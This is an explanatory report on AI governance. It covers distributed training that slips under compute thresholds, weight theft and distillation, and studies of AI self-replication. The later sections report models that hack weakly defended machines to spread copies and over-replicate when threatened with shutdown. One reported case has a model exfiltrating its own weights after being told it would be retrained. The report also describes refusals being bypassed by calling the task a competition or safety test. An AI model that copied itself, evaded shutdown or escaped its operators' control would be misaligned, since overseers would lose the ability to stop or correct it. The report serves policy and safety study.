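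Google DeepMind's newest version also lets sites train without waiting for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinator that merges updates from whichever sites have sent them. In tests, models with up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones. In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the new method kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for the standard method.

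Douillard's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), reports that the team has also used the method between real data centres, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Google says it aims to use idle and older chips and to keep training when hardware fails.

Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't always hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run split among a dozen sites. Each site would draw about 800 megawatts, 80 times as much as a data centre that inspectors can already find.

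Smaller groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections. For *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) let anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips join or leave the training as they liked. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time and compressed their updates more than 146-fold before uploading them. Because some updates might be useless or harmful, a validator program scored them and selected which to use. The model has 72 billion parameters and is roughly as good as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did worse on several other tests.

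In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, using mostly consumer graphics chips. The training ran on 330 machines over 40 days, at 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre. Each contributor's machine held only one slice of the model and passed its results to a machine with the next slice. No participant ever had the complete weights, so a regulator would have had trouble deciding whom to license.

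These runs are still small. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the strictest proposed cap and 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up with leading models in five or six years.

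Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, mainly because volunteers would have to pool so many chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulated proteins. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4 but not today's leading models.

### What would it cost to stay below a registration limit?

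A company or government that already owns chips doesn't need volunteers. It could divide them among sites too small to require registration. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models this for the strictest proposal, which would register every cluster faster than 16 H100s. Over a 100-megabit connection, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much as in a single data centre. Larger runs would be much more expensive:

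| Threshold crossed | Cost of hardware | Compute needed for an equally good model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The figures in the last column fall below those in the first because small sites have little memory. The developer has to make the model smaller than ideal and train it on more text to use the same compute. An owner who spent $3.8 billion would break a ban at 10^26 FLOP, but the model would be only about as good as one trained with a fifth as much compute in a proper data centre. Low thresholds are therefore the easiest to evade, and models trained to evade them lose little quality.

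These cost estimates are uncertain because they depend on the owner being able to train undetected for up to two years, and on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. Rahman extrapolates from these experiments to models up to 300 times larger. But even if breaking the lowest threshold cost ten times more than estimated, many companies could still afford it.

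Rahman's answer is to limit memory as well as speed. A cluster would have to be registered if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if it was slower than 16 H100s. An evader would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and breaking a ban at 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more.

A 50% higher price would not stop a determined government. The additional sites may be a bigger obstacle, because each needs people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of those people could reveal the project. The memory limit is also less effective if developers can cheaply split a model between sites, as the Pluralis-8B team did. Rahman expects splitting to reduce quality, but nobody has measured the loss in a model near the frontier.

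Distributed training does much less to weaken a limit on the number of AI systems. Dividing chips among sites doesn't create more chips, and it wastes some of their computing power. Rahman therefore considers a registry that tracks most of the world's chips especially effective against distributed training. Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic to help little, because these sites need no more bandwidth than many households have.

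### Capability gained after the main training run

A threshold that counts only the main training run misses what a model gains from later stages of training and from reasoning for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold might match models above it, given enough computing time per task. The main obstacle in early 2025 was that many methods stopped improving with more computing time. The paper suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of computing time per task.

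Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effect of additional inference depends on who uses it. If customers need it to get good results, open-weight models become somewhat less important, since someone who downloads the weights also needs many chips to get the best out of them. If developers use it during training, it helps them make better models.

Reinforcement learning is the main example of inference during training. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts takes most of the chip time. This work is easy to spread across different places because each machine can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in different places to train a 32-billion-parameter model this way. The machines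 making attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights.

This complicates inspection. A machine that only makes attempts is doing inference, so a power meter that distinguishes training from inference would classify it correctly but would not show that its output was being used to train a model. To enforce a cap that covered this work, inspectors would have to find out where the attempts were sent.

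Long reasoning may still need large clusters. Barnett notes that if reaching a dangerous level of capability this way takes a lot of compute, only clusters that inspectors already monitor may be able to do it. Whether a smaller cluster would be enough depends on how long the user is willing to wait.

In a job like OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes problem, 10,000 agents work for 88 hours. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second using a model with 50 billion active parameters, together they would perform about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a sixtieth of the strictest proposed cap on training compute. At one chip per agent, the job would occupy a 10-megawatt site, which satellites can find. A hundred such chips could do the same work in a year in an ordinary-looking building. A limit on chips would therefore slow this kind of work, but a cap on training would not affect it once the model existed.

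### Small models and new designs

Some capable models already run on a single consumer machine. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes if each weight is rounded to four bits. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that run on a single high-end gaming card performed about as well as the leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

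Small models can still take a lot of computing power to train. A gaming card with a fifth of an H100's speed, running at 40% utilisation, would need about 300 years to repeat the training of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Governments can therefore still restrict who trains new small models, at least until training becomes much cheaper.

The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on much less power than today's AI systems use. It draws about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip draws up to 700. Over 20 years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Assuming 40% utilisation and 1.25 kilowatts per chip, a training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would use about 87 million kilowatt-hours, or roughly 25,000 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's efficiency, because it leaves out what evolution contributed before birth and because no person learns as many subjects as a leading model.

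The brain may not need much computing either. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. At that speed, a brain would perform about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in its first 20 years, which is below even the strictest proposed cap on training. Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, and if the brain needs a hundred times more computing, the total would be well above that cap.

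This evidence doesn't show when anyone will build such a system. Carlsmith warns that the right software may be very hard to create, and scientists have known for decades that the brain uses little power but haven't been able to copy its efficiency. A more efficient design might also need a new kind of chip. In that case, governments would have years of warning while companies built factories, and governments could try to control those factories. If the design ran on existing chips, governments might get no warning, and many unregistered machines could suddenly be able to run such a system.

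Barnett considers a completely new approach to AI more speculative than continued improvement of existing methods, but almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't take back a method once researchers know it, although they can, at least in principle, reclaim hidden chips.

### Can developers build in the limits?

Developers can also choose designs with fewer dangerous capabilities. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI doesn't have to be a single general agent with its own long-term goals. Companies could instead build many services that each do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. Together, these services could do everything a general agent could do, including developing new services.

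AI development has only partly gone in that direction. Companies now train general models that can do thousands of tasks, because training on everything works better than building a separate system for each task. They sell many of these models as agents that pursue a goal for hours with little supervision. A general model can still act as a limited service if its operator gives it one task and few tools, but that limit comes from how the operator uses the model, so someone with the weights can remove it.

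In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre would restrict a narrower set of AI systems. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems that are strong in only one or two of these. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes extremely well but is narrow and takes no actions of its own. A self-driving car acts autonomously, but only on roads.

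This would leave many of AI's benefits available, but autonomy is the hardest of the three to limit through design. A developer can turn a general, intelligent model into an agent by running it in a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries that step out. This requires no new training and hardly any compute beyond what the agent uses. A ban on the combination would therefore have to cover how people use models as well as how developers train them. Limits on generality or intelligence are harder to undo, because the owner would have to train the missing abilities into the model.

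Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the best-tested way to create such a gap. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out texts that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones and did about as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

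That resistance is substantial compared with earlier safeguards, but small compared with the compute available to a serious attacker. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than nine hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. The attacker's main obstacle is collecting enough of the right material. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in their instructions, so filtering gives less protection if a model can search the internet.

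Filtering training data may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed it by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models were only as good at medical text as unfiltered models trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. These models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend holds for frontier models.

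Filters can miss things, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to address that in *Beyond Data Filtering*. During training, they directed what the model learned about biology into one set of weights, which they then deleted. Recovering the lost knowledge took seven times as many further training steps as it did after a standard method of making a finished model forget. Their largest model had only about 250 million parameters.

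All three experiments removed knowledge of a particular subject, so they don't show that developers can remove a general skill such as planning or persuasion, which a model could learn from almost any kind of text. Bostrom's doubt about restricting data also applies, since a very capable model might infer some of the missing facts. A developer who wants the dangerous ability can train a new model on unfiltered data, and only controls on training could prevent that.

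## Can people be stopped from copying a trained model?

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection can transfer in about three hours. Eighteen H100 GPUs have just enough memory to hold them.

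Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte, which is tiny compared with the tens of thousands of chips used to train a leading model. Training also produces many copies, because different groups of chips each hold the weights and developers regularly save checkpoints so they can resume after a failure.

Leaving aside models that copy themselves, a model's abilities spread when its developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or a rival trains a new model on the original's outputs.

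### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute. Anyone can keep the file, pass it on and run it on private machines. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often undo this easily. Some open models rarely refuse harmful requests even without such changes. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

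The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

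Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026, and a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for tests they can see, so the private tests may be the better guide. Laboratories may also have a model that reaches a given score long before they sell one.

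Keeping a dangerous ability inside closed models therefore seems to delay its spread by two to ten months. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models had made it pointless to debate restricting Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. AISI's tests suggest this was premature. GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI tested, performed like closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos Preview brought one of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

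AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but that time may be short. According to Epoch AI, by late October GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### The case for open release

Open weights have benefits. A hospital or a ministry can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not changing or disappearing. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open models can also be far cheaper. One of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

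If all the best models are closed, a few companies and the governments with authority over them also decide who may use the models and on what terms. Open weights give universities, smaller companies and other countries an alternative. These users still need hardware, and eighteen H100s at $30,000 each cost $540,000, but they can rent it instead of buying it.

Publishing weights can also increase the number of running copies. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own chips. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which competes with open-weight models, has called a world dominated by them "a dystopian hellscape".

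The benefits of publishing a model's weights don't depend on doing so the day the model launches. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot sold access to the model from 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Twelve days is short for outside testing. A longer wait would let evaluators look for dangerous abilities while the developer could still decide against release.

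### Stealing the weights

A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and the laboratory may never have sold that model, so a thief can get capabilities that open models don't yet have. Sharing weights with selected people also risks a leak. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-level scale that grades the protection of model weights by which attackers it should stop. Level one should stop amateurs, level three criminal groups and insiders, and level five the most capable states, even when they make the theft a top priority.

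Laboratories' descriptions of their security can be hard to place on this scale. For GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, OpenAI listed encrypted checkpoints and tighter access controls among its measures, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. An outsider can't tell from such a list whether the measures would stop a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic was more specific in May 2025, when it said its new safeguards should stop most attackers but did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that singled the company out. RAND's top two levels address attacks by such states.

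### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation lets a rival acquire much of a model's ability without getting the file. Companies also routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from the adversarial kind.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told the US Senate Banking Committee that people linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). By the autumn, Tom's Hardware's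 *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* was reporting 151 million exchanges for Alibaba.

The campaign described in June came to 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A busy programmer could easily send 26 a day, so a provider has to look for patterns across accounts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes efforts since early July to extract the hidden reasoning that the company's models produce before they answer. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking into any database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI did not offer hard evidence.

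The strongest official accusation comes from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their AI development. Some details are hard to reconcile with that claim. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but R1 first came out about seven months before GPT-5, so GPT-5 could only have helped with later versions. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, which had been out for less than six weeks when Moonshot unveiled K3. Such data might have helped in the last stages of training, but it can't explain the whole model.

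Chinese commentators reject the accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports Moonshot's reply that K3's gains came from the company's own innovations in model design, and argues that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences.

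That argument would be stronger if the defences had already worked well. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, the September model. The rate fell to 0.2% only with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), and OpenAI published that result in November, after K3.1 Pro came out. Nobody has shown how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

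A cap on training compute would barely restrict the distillation itself. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, training a model with 50 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the strictest proposed cap. But the rival needs a capable model to start from, and training that model takes far more compute, so a cap that counted all the compute used to produce a model would still restrict the rival.

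### What the defences protect

| Defence | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access only through a hosted service | Customers copying the weights | Theft from the provider; distillation |
| Few people with access | Most insiders, and many stolen passwords | The people who still have access |
| Encrypted storage | Theft of a drive or a stored file | Weights in use, which the chip has to decrypt |
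| Confidential computing | Other software on the machine, and its administrators | Flaws in the chip's own security |
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying the whole file over the network | Someone carrying out a drive; distillation |

In confidential computing, a chip receives the key to a model's weights only after it has proved which software it is running, and it then shields the weights from the rest of the machine. This lets a developer run its model in another company's data centre without trusting that company's staff. The protection depends on the chip's hardware security.

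Limits on outgoing data can make a model's weights slow to steal because the weights are far larger than the text a service normally sends out. Ten thousand simultaneous conversations, each producing 50 tokens a second, generate only about 2 megabytes of text a second. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief who secretly used 1% of it would need more than two years to copy out Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes. A real limit would have to be looser, because services also send out images and video, and staff sometimes need to move weights between sites.

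None of this stops distillation, since a provider can't sell answers without letting customers read them. Providers can look for suspicious accounts and share what they find with each other. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would harm any honest customer the provider wrongly suspected. OpenAI's improvement from 54% to 0.2% applies only to hidden reasoning, so a rival can still train on the visible answers.

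All these defences also depend on the developer wanting to stop its weights from spreading, so they do little if the developer, or its government, wants to keep a secret copy.

### Can anyone prove that a model is gone?

Suppose two rival states agree that a model is too dangerous to keep, and its developer deletes it. Inspectors can watch technicians erase the drives, but they can't establish that no other copy exists. With chips, they can at least compare the number they find with the number the factories made, but there is no such production record for copies of a file.

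Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even a tamper-proof log of every copy made during training would not be enough, because someone might recover the weights from physical signals the hardware gives off. The developer, which has the machines, could do this much more easily than an outsider. Someone might also have moved a copy out of the building before inspectors arrived.

This is a large part of Barnett's case for not letting anyone train such a model, and the difference in scale supports it. Inspectors could visit every data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, but eighteen H100s draw about 23 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary office building.

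Barnett acknowledges that prevention is seriously difficult because nobody knows what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. A ban strict enough to prevent every dangerous model would also prevent many harmless ones. If governments waited for proof of danger, the model would already exist, and they could not verify that it had been deleted.

Deleting a model still has some value when nobody can prove that every copy is gone. If a company erases its known copies, fewer employees can misuse or steal the model, and anyone who keeps a copy has to hide it. That may satisfy a government dealing with a company under its own laws, but it is unlikely to satisfy a rival state, especially if a ban on further training has made old models more valuable. A stolen copy soon falls behind while developers keep releasing better models, but after a ban, the last model trained before it could remain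 among the best in the world for years.

### What control over chips could still do

Once weights have spread, governments can still restrict the hardware that runs them. Barnett describes two ways to do this at monitored data centres. Inspectors could look for forbidden uses, such as weapons development, or allow the chips to run only approved models. A list of forbidden models would be easier to evade than a list of approved ones, because a little more training changes the weights and therefore their digital fingerprint.

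Controls on copying are weakest for small private clusters. The proposal to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory would barely cover one that holds all of Kimi K3 at four bits per weight, and a 1-terabyte model would fit below the limit. An owner could also stay under the limit by keeping some of the weights in ordinary memory, though the model would then answer more slowly.

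A cluster of sixteen H100s might support hundreds of conversations with a copied model at once, which is plenty for someone who wants help with a single attack but far too little to replace a large company's workforce or run big AI experiments. Restricting hardware can therefore still limit how many copies can run after the weights have spread, but it offers little protection against a dangerous answer that someone needs only once.

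Controls on large computing clusters become less effective as developers fit the same ability into smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that models running on a single gaming card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. This suggests a government that controlled every large cluster might have about a year before a comparable model ran on home hardware, unless it also restricted the training of smaller models.

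## Can AI systems copy themselves?

An AI agent that can use a computer could in principle set up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help, which researchers call self-replication. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) add that the copy must be able to do everything the original can and must keep running if the original stops.

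Controls on copying depend on a person deciding where each instance runs, which would no longer be the case if a system could spread by itself.

The realistic way for an AI system to replicate itself is to copy its weights file. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tried the alternative, in which a model trains its own offspring. This worked for tiny models that could do nothing except reproduce, but it is currently too expensive for large models. Copying the file avoids that expense. Hintze argues that because the copies are exact, they can't evolve by natural selection as living things do.

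### Four abilities

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four things an AI system would have to do to copy itself: obtain money and computing power, get hold of model weights, set up a copy on new hardware, and keep that copy running for a long time. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to test these abilities and gave them to five leading models.

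The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. At the hardest setting, it met that threshold in nine families. The threshold is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would meet it. The models could rent cloud computers and copy out model weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

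RepliBench tested each skill separately, so its results are weak evidence of whether a model could replicate itself from start to finish. If self-replication took four steps and a model had an independent 50% chance of completing each one, it would complete all four in about 6% of attempts.

### Can a model do it when told to?

In March 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication by telling 32 AI systems to copy themselves, with ten trials each. Eleven succeeded at least once, including one with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. However, the systems were copying themselves to a virtual machine on the researchers' own server, and the researchers had given them access to it.

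*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Neither study required a system to find resources, avoid detection and keep spreading. In other tests, "self-replication" refers to much simpler tasks. In *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), eight models completed 65% of the tasks, but the hardest kind of copying involved moving a program, without any model weights, between neighbouring virtual machines.

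Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, made the test harder in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to break into another machine before it could install a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

| Model | Weights it copied | Successful runs, without refusals | Refusals |
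|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |

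The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, from the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to that of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This was mainly because the newer model was better at moving a very large file and getting the software to work on an unfamiliar machine, rather than because of better hacking. Opus 4 already took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight, while Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35.

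The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight model from Alibaba rather than copies of themselves, because they have no access to their own weights. Only the Qwen models in the table copied themselves.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. In a larger set of trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

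The targets were very weakly defended websites that the researchers had built, each with one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection. Breaking into a website also revealed a password for the whole machine, which real websites rarely expose. The researchers gave the agent the target's address and made sure the target had suitable chips and enough disk space.

Anthropic published a similar test in October 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 installed an 8-billion-parameter model on all eight machines in an isolated network in four of five runs, and on seven in the other. GLM-5.2 is far larger than the model it spread, so this was not strict self-replication either.

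The Anthropic researchers also let each generation give the next its notes on solving technical problems, which raised the success rate for installation from 45% to as much as 84%. This qualifies Hintze's point about exact copies, because a population of copies could still adapt by sharing what it has learned, even though the weights stay the same.

Smaller models are close to being able to copy themselves. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026) reports that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps separately but still make mistakes when doing them all in sequence. Anthropic expected such models to complete the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

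### Do models copy themselves unasked?

All these success rates come from models that researchers had told to copy themselves or spread another model. The evidence on whether a model would do so on its own is weaker.

The largest test comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 21 models in charge of an online service running on a cluster of computers. The instructions did not mention replication. In one setting, the service was overloaded and the model had to restore normal operation. In the other, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service, and the model had to keep it available. Each model had ten trials per setting, and the researchers counted how often it made more copies than the task needed.

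Whether a model made too many copies depended heavily on the setting. When the service was overloaded, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B made too many in every trial and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. When the service was under threat, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many in 90% of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none. Eleven of the 21 models made too many copies at least once under threat. A model that is cautious in one test may therefore not be cautious in another.

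The study is weaker evidence of a drive to replicate than its headline result suggests. Starting more copies is the normal way to handle an overloaded service, and the agents already had permission to control the cluster. The closed models copied only the agent program and its settings. Those copies still depended on the developer's servers, so the developer could have stopped them all.

In a more informative variation of the test, the researchers forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then made copies in 20% of trials instead of 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made none, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial. When the researchers then added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini's rate rose to 30%. They describe this rise as concerning, but it amounts to one more trial out of ten.

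In other experiments, models have copied themselves after prompting or special training. Xudong Pan of Fudan found that models given a little prompting would break into remote computers and copy themselves there to gain resources, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

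AISI, by contrast, has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In several security exercises, Claude broke into real organisations' systems because it took them for part of the test. Anthropic said, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of these cases. Anthropic is describing its own product, but its account is consistent with AISI's results.

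Current models therefore seem to copy themselves mainly when someone asks them to or puts them under a particular kind of pressure. This is only slightly reassuring for open-weight models, because a single person can give the instruction. The Qwen models often refused to break into the target, but Air and colleagues could overcome these refusals by describing the task as a competition or a safety test.

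### Could the copies survive?

Anthropic said in October 2026 that it knew of no AI system replicating out of control. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert O'Reilly says that malicious software has copied itself for decades, but that as far as he knows, nobody has done this in the wild with a language model that runs on the victim's machine.

Whether a population of copies grows depends on how many new copies each one makes before defenders remove it:

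new copies per copy = machines attacked × chance of success per attack

The population grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. At the 6% success rate that Qwen3.5-122B had on the third target, each copy would have to attack 17 machines, while at Opus 4.6's 81%, two would be enough. These rates apply to machines with no defences, and they could be many times lower against well-protected ones.

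Copying can be much faster than detection. In Palisade's tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one would become a million in 20 hours, but they would run out of suitable machines long before that. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have the right chips, are reachable from the internet and are easy enough to break into.

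A worm (a program that spreads from one computer to another) built at the University of Toronto was tested on a more varied, simulated network. It used a language model to plan its attacks and exploited nearly three-quarters of the network, according to Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in his newsletter that the worm's model fits on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The worm therefore needed to capture some machines with such a chip to run the model.

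Experts disagree about how easily defenders would notice a self-copying model. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, specialists say that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that AI companies move files of this size all the time. Both are probably right, but about different networks. The organisations with the machines best suited to running a copy handle such traffic routinely, but they also have reason to notice if a stranger is using their expensive chips.

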